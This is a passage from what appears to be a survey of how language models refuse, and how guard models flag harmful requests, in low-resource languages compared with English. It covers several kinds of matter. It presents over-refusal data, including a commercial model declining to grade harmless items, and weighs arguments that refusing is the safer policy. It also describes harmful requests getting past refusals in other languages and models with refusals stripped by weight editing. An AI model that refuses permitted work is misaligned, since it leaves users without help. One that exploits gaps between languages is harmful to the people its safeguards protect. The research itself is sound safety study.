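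Abstaining may also do more harm in some languages than in others. Jones and colleagues describe abstention as a natural approach "when errors are costly but abstentions are manageable," for example when a hospital can pass a difficult case to a specialist. An English speaker who gets no answer can usually look elsewhere online, while a speaker of a low-resource language may find nothing. If abstaining carries a penalty a, the threshold falls to (k − a)/(1 + k). With k at 3 and a at 0.5, it drops from 0.75 to 0.625. But people with few other sources are less able to check a wrong answer, which makes errors more harmful and raises k. The right threshold for a low-resource language could therefore be higher or lower than for English, depending on which effect is larger.

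Hedging is sometimes better than answering plainly or abstaining. Wen and colleagues cite research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less willing to accept a system's answers. A hedged answer therefore gives users some information while making them less likely to rely on a mistake. A model whose caution was justified would probably hedge often in a low-resource language and refuse harmless questions only when a mistake could be serious.

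### When the concern is harm

The reject rule covers the risk of a wrong answer. When a request might be dangerous, the model can make a different pair of mistakes: it can help with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. Let a wrongful refusal cost 1 and wrongful help cost C, and let q be the probability that the request is harmful. Helping has an expected cost of qC, and refusing has an expected cost of 1 − q. Refusing is better if qC > 1 − q, which means

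q > 1 / (1 + C).

Suppose 2% of all requests are harmful, and a request arrives in a language the model cannot read at all. The model can use only the overall rate, so q is 2% for every request in that language. The table shows the losses for 100 such requests, 2 harmful and 98 harmless.

| | C = 20 | C = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse if the probability of harm is above | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Cost of helping with all 100 | 40 | 200 |
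| Cost of refusing all 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Better policy | Help with everything | Refuse everything |

The model is equally uncertain in both columns, yet the best policy switches from helping with everything to refusing everything at C = 49. Uncertainty alone therefore does not imply more refusal. The case for refusing more in a low-resource language also requires wrongful help to be at least about 50 times as bad as wrongful refusal. That is plausible for requests about biological weapons but much less so for requests about insults. In practice, a model that can't read a request also has milder options than refusing, such as asking the user to rephrase it.

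The result also depends on the overall rate of harmful requests. In safety tests this rate is often near 50%, far above both thresholds in the table, so a model that could not read a request but knew it came from a safety test should refuse it under either threshold. This could partly explain why, in the experiment by Garg and colleagues, telling models about a safety test raised refusal of harmless requests more in the Indic languages than in English. A warning about a test gives a model more reason to change its response when it is unsure whether a request is harmless than when it can clearly see that it is. The explanation fits the justified-caution view, but the experiment was not designed to test it.

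### What principled caution would look like

If extra refusals are justified caution, four things should be true:

- Refusal should rise with the chance of error. Within a language, the model should decline the questions it would get wrong more often than those it would get right.
- Refusal should fall when the same content is easier to read, for example when the user adds an English translation or uses simpler wording.
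- The reply should name uncertainty as the reason. It should state that the model may have misunderstood the question or may not know the answer, rather than that the request is dangerous.
- Refusal of harmful requests should not drop. A model that becomes more careful in an unfamiliar language should refuse at least as many of them as it does in English.

Some evidence already goes against the first prediction. Wen and colleagues cite a finding that models abstained less often when predicting elections in Africa and Asia, regions that their training data probably covers less well. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026), a study of unsolvable maths problems, found that under one type of prompt, models adapted to French or Greek abstained most in the language they were adapted to, even on solvable problems. More training in a language should have reduced these mistaken abstentions.

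The third prediction is easy to check. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline questions they should not answer directly, looks for replies that admit a lack of knowledge, express high uncertainty or point out a problem with the question. A stock apology about harmful content would not qualify. But a model can give a qualifying reply out of habit. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, found that adding an extra answer option could be enough to make models abstain on questions they were able to answer. The correct answer was still present in the models' written reasoning and in the activations of their middle layers. Ling, Liu and colleagues conclude that models learn to imitate the surface form of abstention.

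Ling and colleagues also found that harder problems made this habit stronger. If refusals rise with difficulty, habit could therefore explain part of the rise, so the first prediction is less conclusive than it seems. Making the same content easier to read is a better test because the question stays the same. But a faulty filter that reacts to Kannada script would also refuse less often once the request was in English. No single prediction can establish that a refusal is principled.

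Some grading schemes would also penalise the behaviour that this view recommends. *AfriGuard* counts a reply as safe only if it shows an understanding of the danger. A model that honestly said its Yoruba was too weak to be sure what the user wanted could therefore score badly, even though a careful person would do the same.

### The objection from harmful requests

The main objection to the view concerns the fourth prediction. Models often refuse fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages, and sometimes far fewer, as Dahir found in Somali, whereas a cautious model would become stricter about them. A general loss of ability to follow instructions could also cause this drop, so Aziz and colleagues measured refusal of harmful and harmless requests separately. They found that the failure was selective, since models often answered harmful requests in low-resource languages while still answering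 harmless ones.

Harmless requests can show the same pattern. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and a Gemini model neutral sentences about social groups to complete. GPT-5.2 refused 169 prompts in English and none in Swahili, while the Gemini model refused none in either language. According to the study, particular English words triggered the refusals. If unfamiliarity made GPT-5.2 more careful, it should have refused more often in Swahili.

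A defender of the view can reply that caution about competence is separate from caution about harm, as in the scheme by Wen and colleagues. A model could be right to doubt its answer to a harmless question and still miss the harm in another request. If so, a drop in refusals of harmful requests shows a weakness in detecting harm, but not that the extra refusals of harmless requests are unjustified.

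Poor comprehension could produce both changes even in a model that weighs the two kinds of error perfectly. Suppose again that 2% of requests are harmful. In English, the model detects signs of danger in 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. In a language it reads less well, it detects them in 60% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. A request in that language then has about an 11% chance of being harmful if the model detects signs of danger, and about a 0.9% chance if it doesn't. With C at either 20 or 100, the model should refuse the requests with signs of danger and help with the rest, as in English. Its refusal rate would fall from 95% to 60% on harmful requests and rise from 1% to 10% on harmless ones, the same direction of change that Garg and colleagues saw in the two Qwen models.

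This version of the reply makes the view less distinctive. The model in the example is no more cautious in the other language than in English, because it applies the same threshold to worse information. Its extra refusals are reasonable given what it can detect, but they result from poor comprehension.

Weak ability could also justify refusing fewer harmful requests. If a model's Somali is too poor to help a criminal, wrongful help does less damage and C is lower. In the table above, cutting C from 100 to 20 changed the best policy from refusing everything to helping with everything. When Dahir's models did not refuse, most of their replies were unclear, so their low refusal rates may have done little harm.

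Neither form of the reply holds for a model that gives a coherent, useful answer to a harmful request. The model must have interpreted the request well enough to fulfil it, and its answer is good enough to do damage, so a cautious model would have refused.

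## The view that filters and thresholds are miscalibrated outside English

Another explanation is that developers have set the threshold for refusal in the wrong place for languages other than English. On this view, a system can still roughly tell harmful requests from harmless ones in Burmese or Amharic. It scores each request for harm and refuses when the score passes the threshold, but the developer checked that threshold mainly on English text. The system therefore refuses too many harmless requests in languages where scores run higher than in English, and lets through too many harmful ones where scores run lower.

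Miscalibration would explain why studies disagree about whether refusal rises or falls outside English, since scores could shift up in one model and down in another. It would also be easy to fix, because a developer would only need to set a new cut-off for each language.

### From text to score to decision

The view fits guard models best, because they produce an explicit score. Many guards are language models that read the text, often with a list of types of harm, and output a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". They compute a probability for each word, and the probability of "unsafe" can serve as the score.

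The usual cut-off is 0.5. Suppose a guard scores a request for a forged land deed at 0.9 in English and 0.3 in Burmese. At that cut-off, it will block the English version and pass the Burmese one, even if almost no harmless Burmese request scores above 0.1. Some commercial filters return a level instead (Microsoft's, for example, uses a scale from 0 to 7), but someone still has to decide which levels count as harmful.

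Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, tested about 20 guards and chat models in English and seven languages used in Southeast Asia. They argue that the standard cut-off of 0.5 is often a poor choice. They measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a guard misses harm or raises false alarms. For two guards, Google's ShieldGemma 9B and Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 was highest with a cut-off of around 0.1. The standard cut-off therefore seems to be more a convention than a value tuned on English.

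English has more influence on the scores themselves, through the training data. According to *PL-Guard* (2025), a safety test for Polish, Llama Guard supports eight languages, of which only Hindi and Thai are not European. Developers have also had few tests for checking cut-offs in other languages. Yong and colleagues cite a 2024 review in which every public safety test included English and only two covered a second language, Chinese.

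### What a new cut-off can repair

A simplified example shows when a new cut-off would help. Suppose scores for harmless and harmful requests each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the guard flags every request that scores above 1.5. In English, harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones average 3. The cut-off is 1.5 standard deviations from each average, so the guard misses 6.7% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 6.7% of harmless ones.

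Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Then:

- the share of harmful requests missed is Φ(1.5 − harmful average);
- the share of harmless requests flagged is 1 − Φ(1.5 − harmless average);
- the AUC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, is Φ(gap between the averages / √2).

The table compares English with three ways scores could change in another language. The last column gives the error rates after moving the cut-off to the midpoint between the two averages, where the two types of error are equally common.

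| Scores | Harmless average | Harmful average | Harm missed | False alarms | AUC | Each error at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 3 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0.98 | 6.7% |
| Both groups fall | −1.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.98 | 6.7% |
| Only the harmful group falls | 0 | 1.5 | 50% | 6.7% | 0.86 | 23% |
| The groups close up | 1 | 2 | 31% | 31% | 0.76 | 31% |

If both groups' scores fall by the same amount, the failure is purely miscalibration. The guard misses half of all harmful requests but still ranks requests as well as it did in English, and lowering the cut-off to 0 restores the English error rates exactly.

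If only the scores of harmful requests fall, a new cut-off helps but does not restore English performance. The guard still misses 50% of harmful requests at the old cut-off. Its AUC of 0.86 looks respectable, but more harmful requests now score like harmless ones. Lowering the cut-off to 0.75 reduces misses to 23% but raises false alarms from 6.7% to 23%.

If the groups move closer together, the cut-off is already at the midpoint, so moving it either way would reduce one error only by increasing the other.

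Raising or lowering a guard's cut-off trades missed harmful requests against wrongly flagged harmless ones. Shifting the scores of both groups together has the same effect. If a guard makes more of both errors in Burmese than in English, a shift can't be the whole explanation. The guard is worse at separating harmful requests from harmless ones in Burmese, and recalibration can't remove all of the extra errors.

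This test works only for one language at a time. If a guard's scores run high in Tamil and low in Burmese, averaging the two languages' results could show both false positives and false negatives rising, even though a separate cut-off for each language would fix the problem.

### The same requests in Burmese and English

To avoid the distortions of machine translation, Tasawong and colleagues had native speakers choose local topics, such as festivals, taboos and public figures, and write a harmless and a harmful prompt about each in both English and their own language. The Burmese part has 210 harmless and 210 harmful prompts.

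The table compares five models on these prompts. Gemma 3 27B is a chat model instructed to act as a guard, and the others are dedicated guards. The rates of missed harm are calculated from the F1 scores and false-positive rates that Tasawong and colleagues published. The last two columns give the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, regardless of the cut-off. This is not the same measure as the AUC above. On these prompts, guessing would score about 50 and a perfect ranking 100.

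| Model | Harm missed, English (%) | Harm missed, Burmese (%) | False alarms, English (%) | False alarms, Burmese (%) | Ranking, English | Ranking, Burmese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 48 | 91 | 0 | 0 | 98.4 | 91.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 25 | 52 | 0 | 0 | 99.1 | 94.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5 | 4 | 4 | 17 | 98.1 | 94.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 35 | 35 | 1 | 19 | 96.8 | 78.1 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 8B | 10 | 23 | 1 | 10 | 99.5 | 90.9 |

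ShieldGemma's results are the best evidence for the miscalibration view. It missed 91% of harmful Burmese prompts but had a ranking score of 91.7, so most harmful prompts must have scored above most harmless ones but below the cut-off. A lower cut-off would catch many of them with few false alarms. The cut-off is also too high in English, though the effect is worse in Burmese. ShieldGemma ranked English prompts almost perfectly but still missed 48% of the harmful ones.

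Llama Guard 3 had a milder version of the same problem. Gemma 3 erred in the opposite direction, with four times as many false alarms in Burmese and about the same number of misses. A single adjustment for Burmese would therefore make one of these models worse.

The remaining two models show more than a shift. Llama Guard 4 raised far more false alarms in Burmese without catching any more harm, and its ranking score fell by almost 19 points. PolyGuard-Qwen both raised more false alarms and missed more harm in Burmese, despite its family's training set of 1.91 million conversations in 17 languages (*PolyGuard*, 2025). PL-Guard notes that this set relies heavily on machine translation. PolyGuard-Ministral 8B, a guard from the same family built on a different language model, changed mainly in how much harm it missed. Its miss rate rose from 9% to 43%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to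 2%.

Burmese is one of the hardest languages in the test, but some of the same guards did about as well in Indonesian, which has far more web text, as in English. PolyGuard-Qwen missed 20% of harmful prompts in both Indonesian and the matching English, with almost no false alarms in either. Llama Guard 3 missed 39% in both. These results make it more likely that scarce data, rather than any departure from English, makes a guard's scores less reliable.

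### How much recalibration would recover

Tasawong and colleagues also tested the models on 600 prompts from existing English safety tests, which annotators translated with the help of Google Translate and then edited. The errors shifted in the same direction as on the native prompts. From English to Burmese, Llama Guard 3's misses rose from 21% to 43%, Gemma 3's false alarms rose from 44% to 71%, and both of PolyGuard-Qwen's errors rose. The pattern therefore probably does not come from how either test was written.

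These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a new cut-off could help, if the scores behave like the bell curves in the example. For Llama Guard 3, the gap between the harmful and harmless averages would be about 2.0 standard deviations in English and 1.4 in Burmese. The best balanced cut-off in Burmese would miss about 24% of harmful content and wrongly flag about 24% of harmless content, compared with 43% and 11% at the standard cut-off. This would lower the sum of the two error rates from 54 points to 48, compared with 33 in English, so recalibration would recover a little over a quarter of the loss relative to English.

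Changing the cut-off would recover almost none of the accuracy that PolyGuard-Qwen loses in Burmese. The guard missed 7% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 34% of harmless ones in English, against 23% and 51% in Burmese. On the same assumption, the gap between its scores for harmful and harmless prompts would fall from 1.9 standard deviations in English to 0.7 in Burmese. Even with the best balanced cut-off, it would miss about 36% of harmful Burmese prompts and wrongly flag about 36% of harmless ones.

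The estimate depends on the shape of the distributions, and real scores can be much more extreme. Tasawong and colleagues found that guards seldom gave middling scores to prompts that annotators had labelled "sensitive", meaning neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful. The guards treated most of them as plainly safe or plainly harmful. If a guard misjudges a harmful Burmese request and scores it near 0, no sensible cut-off will catch it.

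### Error rates in African languages

The guards tested in *AfriGuard* also erred in different directions. Each scenario has two harmless and two harmful prompts, machine-translated into ten African languages and corrected by native speakers. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harm, while the other guards tended to flag harmless prompts. Commercial chat models made far fewer errors of either kind.

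Nearly half of the guards scored 53 or less on a version of F1 where random guessing would score about 50. A guard with such a low score may be unable to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, or it may separate them but have a badly placed cut-off. The researchers got better results by training a small classifier on prompts in African languages as well as English. It had 270 million parameters and was competitive with guards about 30 times its size. Training can improve how well a classifier's scores separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, which moving the cut-off cannot do.

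Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a leading commercial model, also showed signs of over-flagging. *AfriGuard* considered using it to grade replies and reports that it declined to grade 12 of 350 harmless items in English (3.4%) and 40 of 370 in African languages (10.8%). The refusals could have come from the model or from a filter around it, and grading replies is an unusual task, but the result suggests that the problem is not confined to small or old models.

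*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on a different task. Each model received a set of rules and a conversation, and had to decide whether the assistant had broken the rules. The test began with English questions written by 155 experts from six African countries, including doctors, teachers and religious leaders. Language models turned these questions into rules and conversations, which Google Translate then put into ten African languages.

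An F1 score doesn't distinguish missed violations from false alarms. CultureGuard, a multilingual guard, had an F1 of 86.8 in English but 67.0 when both the rules and the conversations were in African languages. Abdullahi and colleagues also found that it missed fewer violations in the African languages than in English. That should have raised its F1, so its false alarms must have increased sharply. If about half of the conversations contained violations, CultureGuard must have wrongly flagged at least half of the acceptable ones. With that same split, a guard that flagged every conversation would also have scored about 67.

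The language of the rules matters too. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, which applies whatever rules the operator supplies, scored 95.1 when the rules and conversations were both in English and 81.5 when only the conversations were in African languages. Translating the rules as well reduced its score to 52.0. The conversations were the same, so the further loss came from the rules, either because the model applied them less accurately or because the translations were poor. A new cut-off might offset part of this loss, but leaving the rules in English would be simpler.

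### When the definition of harm differs

A guard can give the same request the same treatment in two languages and still be miscalibrated, because its definition of harm does not suit the country. Tasawong and colleagues note that some Thai annotators considered criticism of the royal family safe and others did not. A threshold chosen by people elsewhere could be wrong for Thailand even if the guard interpreted Thai without error.

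To test this, they wrote prompts asking for content that encourages people to break local taboos. The models' average ranking score was about 36 points lower on these than on the other prompts about local topics, both in English and in the local languages. Some of that drop is an artefact, because the score falls when harmful prompts are rarer, and only about 22% of the taboo prompts counted as harmful, compared with half of the others. But the similar drop in English suggests that the models lacked knowledge of the taboos rather than ability in the languages.

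An instruction to consider the country's norms helped only one of three models. On taboo prompts in the local languages, the ranking score rose by 7.3 points for a version of Gemma with extra training on Southeast Asian text, but fell by 1.5 points for GPT-4o and 2.7 for Meta's Llama 3.3. Such an instruction seems to help a model only if its training already covered the subject to some extent.

For *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) extracted rules from 17 local regulatory documents in 13 language settings and generated prompts directly in each language, without translation. Some harmless prompts mention a dangerous subject for a legitimate purpose, to test whether a guard reacts to alarming words alone. Their own guard, BabelGuard-7B, can judge a text against a rule that the operator provides. This approach addresses differences in law and custom, but none of the 13 settings,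 which include Dutch, Japanese and Turkish, involves a low-resource language.

### Refusals without a filter

One objection to this view is that many of the refusals did not come from a filter. The over-refusals that Garg and colleagues recorded in Indic languages, for example, came from open chat models. Nobody had set a cut-off such as 0.5 for those refusals, so it isn't obvious what a developer would recalibrate.

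A defender of the view can reply that the model's own decision to refuse works like a threshold. At the start of a reply, the model gives some probability to words that begin a refusal and some to words that begin an answer. Safety training affects how strong the signs of harm must be before the model refuses. This threshold can move even when the request stays the same. A system prompt made Llama 2 refuse harmless questions more often, and a statement that a test was under way made Garg and colleagues' models refuse all kinds of requests more often.

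Results from Gemma 3 27B offer some support for this reply. The model refused more harmful and more harmless prompts in the Indic languages, including Tamil, in the experiment by Garg and colleagues, as a lower threshold would predict. When Tasawong and colleagues used the same model as a guard, its false alarms rose from 1% on English prompts about Singapore to 12% on the Tamil versions, while its misses stayed at 9% to 10%. It seems to lean towards treating Tamil prompts as harmful, both when it classifies them and when it answers them.

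But a shifted threshold does not fully account for Gemma's refusals either. Gemma refused 71.9% of harmful prompts in English and an average of 83.1% in Indic languages. If the bell-curve model holds, lowering the threshold enough to produce that increase would have raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1.0% to about 2.6%, but they rose to 7.4%. The two Qwen models in the same experiment fit the view less well, because they refused more harmless prompts and fewer harmful ones.

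This reply can also be made too easily, because any choice between refusing and answering can be described as a threshold on some hidden score, whatever caused it. The description is informative only if researchers can measure a score that still ranks requests well in the languages where the model fails. A later section covers attempts to measure such a score from models' internal activations, including evidence that scores shift downward in low-resource languages and that a few examples can help reset the threshold.

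A refusal threshold separates only refusals from answers, but many replies in low-resource languages are deflections. *AfriGuard* often found deflections in response to harmful requests and calls the result "incidental non-assistance". It also had a language model grade the replies for linguistic quality from 0 to 100. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.1 in English and 8.4 in the African languages, and changing its refusal threshold would not make those replies coherent.

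## The view that safety training transfers poorly between languages

The way models are trained to refuse might explain the refusals if a misplaced threshold does not. Developers use mostly English examples to teach models to refuse, and on this view the training carries over only partly to other languages. A model could then refuse to help forge a prescription when asked in English but agree when asked in Hausa, even if its Hausa was good enough to understand the request.

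### Before and after safety training

Early evidence for this view came from Meta's Llama 2, a model now several generations old. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan et al., 2024) compared its responses to harmful prompts before and after safety training, in five high-resource languages and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu). Excluding deflections, 77.4% of replies before this training were harmful in the high-resource languages and 80.4% in the low-resource ones. Afterwards, the figures were 35.6% and 57.0%, so most of the gap appeared during safety training.

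However, leaving out deflections excludes most of the replies in low-resource languages. The table gives approximate shares of all replies, calculated from Shen and colleagues' published averages.

| Languages | Training | Refusals (%) | Harmful answers (%) | Deflections (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | Before | 7 | 26 | 67 |
| High-resource | After | 58 | 32 | 9 |
| Low-resource | Before | 5 | 20 | 75 |
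| Low-resource | After | 16 | 21 | 63 |

Safety training raised the refusal rate by about 51 points in the high-resource languages and 11 in the low-resource ones, so it transferred poorly. But the trained model still deflected most low-resource prompts, which suggests that it often could not follow them at all.

Safety training in low-resource languages only partly fixes the problem, which suggests that English-only training data is not the sole cause. Shen and colleagues translated a safety dataset into all ten languages and fine-tuned the base model on equal amounts of each. The harmful share of relevant replies fell by 20 percentage points in the high-resource languages but by only 10 in the low-resource ones. Fine-tuning on a single low-resource language did not help in any language. They concluded that the root of the problem was too little text in these languages during pre-training.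 Their direct test of this was less convincing, because a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pre-training did only 2.4 points better after the same fine-tuning, and the gain was the same in both groups of languages.

### How a lesson in English reaches another language

A language model uses many of the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to process languages such as English and Swahili. Training in one language can therefore change the model's behaviour in another.

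Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse an English request for a forged prescription. The request activates some of the model's internal units, and training adjusts the weights to make a refusal more likely when those units are active. A user later makes the same request in Swahili. The training will also make refusal more likely here if the Swahili request activates many of the same units, but it will have little effect if the request mostly activates others.

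Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, express this mathematically. Training tries to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the wrong kind of reply. The gradient g of the loss lists how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight. After one small training step of size η on English examples, the change in the Swahili loss is approximately

−η × (g_English · g_Swahili).

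The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. For example, a model might have three weights, where the first matters only for English, the last only for Swahili, and the middle one for both. If the English gradient is (3, 1, 0) and the Swahili gradient is (0, 1, 3), their dot product is 1, while the dot product of the English gradient with itself is 10. The step therefore reduces the English loss by 10η and the Swahili loss by only 1η.

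For transfer to occur, the two languages must share a weight, and training in each must move it in the same direction. If the Swahili gradient were (0, −1, 3), the English lesson would increase the Swahili loss by η. Adding Swahili examples with weight α would reduce that loss by ηα times the Swahili gradient's dot product with itself, which is also 10. With α at 1, the Swahili loss would therefore fall by 9η, even though the two gradients have opposite signs on the shared weight.

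The formula approximates a single small training step, and a full training run has thousands. Shared weights can also spread damage. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, cites a finding that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on a new language can weaken the model's refusals even when all the new data is harmless.

### Learning from pairs of replies

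Many recent experiments on transfer use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. In safety training, the preferred reply to a harmful request is usually a refusal and the rejected one is a harmful answer. The model starts as a copy of a fixed reference model, and training increases the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model.

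For a prompt x, a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, the loss is

−log σ( β × [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] ).

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a reply, and π₀ is the probability that the reference model gives to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the method discourages the trained model from moving away from the reference model.

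The two models are identical at the start, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the refusal ten times as likely and the harmful answer a tenth as likely, the bracket rises to about 4.6 and, with β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.49.

The loss depends only on the pairs in the dataset, so if every pair has a harmful request and a preferred refusal, the model isn't trained to answer harmless requests that look dangerous.

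### Twelve European languages

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) used DPO to test whether English data is enough. Their dataset, RefusEU, covers English, German, Italian, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. They call the last six low-resource, but most of the 12 are not low-resource by the usual cutoff of 0.1% of Common Crawl.

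Krasnodębska and colleagues began with two Llama 3.1 models, of 8 and 70 billion parameters, whose refusals other developers had largely removed by editing the weights. They retrained these models with 2,889 pairs per language, using English alone, the six higher-resource languages, all languages except English, or all 12. The test had another 1,400 harmful requests per language, from the same generator as the training data. Before retraining, the models answered 59% and 68% of the test requests, respectively.

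The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer after training on English alone or on all 12 languages.

| Test language | 8B, English only | 8B, all 12 | 70B, English only | 70B, all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| German | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Italian | 2.9 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| French | 4.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Spanish | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
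| Portuguese | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Polish | 2.0 | 5.8 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Czech | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Slovak | 3.6 | 9.2 | 13.5 | 0.7 |
| Slovenian | 2.1 | 1.8 | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| Lithuanian | 3.4 | 6.9 | 8.2 | 0.3 |
| Latvian | 6.2 | 8.9 | 7.5 | 1.1 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.5 |

The larger model's results fit the view that safety training transfers poorly. After safety training on English data alone, the model still answered a fifth of harmful requests in Slovenian and over an eighth in Slovak, while training on data in all 12 languages brought both rates down to 1.5% or less. But English data alone cut the model's average rate from 68% to 5%, so most of the training's effect transferred.

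The smaller model's results do not fit this view. Training on English alone gave it a lower average rate of harmful answers than training on all 12 languages, with a twelfth as many examples. Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained this model on each language separately. In seven of the 11 other languages, including Latvian and Lithuanian, training on English led to fewer harmful answers than training on the test language. Transfer from other languages to English was much weaker, and a model trained only on Latvian answered 35% of harmful requests in English.

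English's advantage may come from Meta's original safety training, which was probably mostly in English. Editing the weights may have suppressed that training without erasing it, and English examples may have been best at restoring it. If so, the experiment measures how well a model relearns refusal, which could be easier than learning it for the first time.

English-only training also reduced the share of the smaller model's replies that were in the language of the prompt, by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Refusing a Slovak request in English is still safe, but it suggests that the model learned to write its refusals in English as well as to refuse.

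The retraining had little effect on general knowledge. On Global MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many languages, the 8B model averaged 52.4% before retraining, 52.4% after the English-only version and 52.0% after the 12-language version. The corresponding scores for the 70B model were 73.0%, 72.9% and 72.7%. These averages cover nine of the training languages, plus Chinese and Korean. Krasnodębska and colleagues did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests, and multiple-choice questions are a poor test of this.

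### Finding the shared parts

Two studies from 2026 tried to locate the parts of a model that transfer refusal from English to other languages, and trained only those parts. Their "non-high-resource" languages include Chinese and Korean as well as Swahili, Bengali and Nepali, so their averages are not limited to low-resource languages.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked for safety neurons in each language, defining a neuron as a single row or column of a weight matrix in a model's attention layers. They switched off each neuron in turn and measured how much the model's output changed, using 802 harmful requests with refusals and 1,000 ordinary requests with normal answers. In each layer, they took the 3% of neurons with the largest effect on the harmful set and discarded any that were also in the top 3% for the ordinary set. The remaining neurons are that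 language's safety neurons, and those also on the English list are its shared safety neurons.

Miao and colleagues instead looked for connected pathways in the feed-forward layers that follow attention. They scored neurons by how much each contributed to a refusal, then linked pairs in neighbouring layers. One kind of link required two neurons to be active together more consistently on harmful requests than on harmless ones. For the other kind, replacing a neuron's activity with its average on harmless text had to change the neuron in the next layer more than altering a random neuron did.

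To test whether these parts matter, both teams disabled them and measured how often the models answered harmfully on AdvBench-x, a set of harmful prompts in several languages. Disabling the shared neurons in Qwen3-8B raised the rate from 18% to 28%, and disabling the shared pathways raised it from 33% to 92%. Disabling equal numbers of random parts had almost no effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, disabling the shared neurons raised the rate only from 34% to 41%, while disabling each language's full set of safety neurons raised it by 37 points, over a slightly different set of languages. The larger increase counts against the claim by Zhang and colleagues that other languages rely strictly on the neurons they share with English.

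### What targeted training changes

Both teams then trained only the English safety neurons or pathways, which make up less than 1% of each model's weights. They used the same kind of harmful requests and refusals in English, along with translations.

In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B's harmful answers to AdvBench-x fell after training from 49% to 1.4% in Swahili and from 40% to 2.1% in Bengali. Harmful requests in other languages also activated more of the shared pathways, and Zhang and colleagues likewise found more shared neurons after training. The gains in Swahili and Bengali are far larger than Llama 2's gains in Hausa and Igbo from translated safety data. The difference in languages may explain some of this, but Llama 3.1 was also pre-trained on much more multilingual text, so the limit Shen and colleagues found may apply less to newer models.

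The choice of weights accounted for only part of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues also trained the same number of randomly chosen neurons on the same data. On MultiJail, another multilingual set of harmful prompts, this cut harmful answers by more than half in Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B but barely helped Qwen3-8B. So the translated data must have produced much of the improvement in two of the three models.

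Both teams also repeated the targeted training with English data alone. The table shows the average rate of harmful answers to MultiJail. The averages include English, and the two teams used different sets of languages.

| Study | Model | Before training (%) | English data only (%) | English and translations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | 10.9 | 23.5 | 1.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 19.9 | 21.7 | 8.8 |
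| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5 | 11.0 | 2.2 |
| Miao and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | 12.3 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Miao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 15.2 | 23.4 | 8.3 |

Adding translations improved the results in every case, while training on English data alone worsened them in three of the five. English data alone helped in one of the two Gemma-2-9B cases and hurt in the other, so transfer from English seems to depend on which weights the training can change as well as on the model.

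However, safety training can reduce harmful answers even in a language missing from the training data. When Zhang and colleagues left only Bengali out of the training data, Llama 3.1's rate of harmful answers in Bengali on AdvBench-x still fell from 66% to 13%. Miao and colleagues found similar transfer to held-out languages in Gemma-2-9B. Training in several languages may strengthen parts of the model that many languages share, while training in English can also strengthen parts used only for English.

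The condition that gradients agree would explain these mixed results, but the evidence for it is indirect because it comes from neuron activity rather than the gradients themselves. Miao and colleagues compared which neurons became more or less active on harmful requests in English and in each other language. The changes were more alike on the shared pathways than on random ones, and generally for languages with more pre-training text. Nepali had one of the weaker matches with English.

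### Are reward models guessing?

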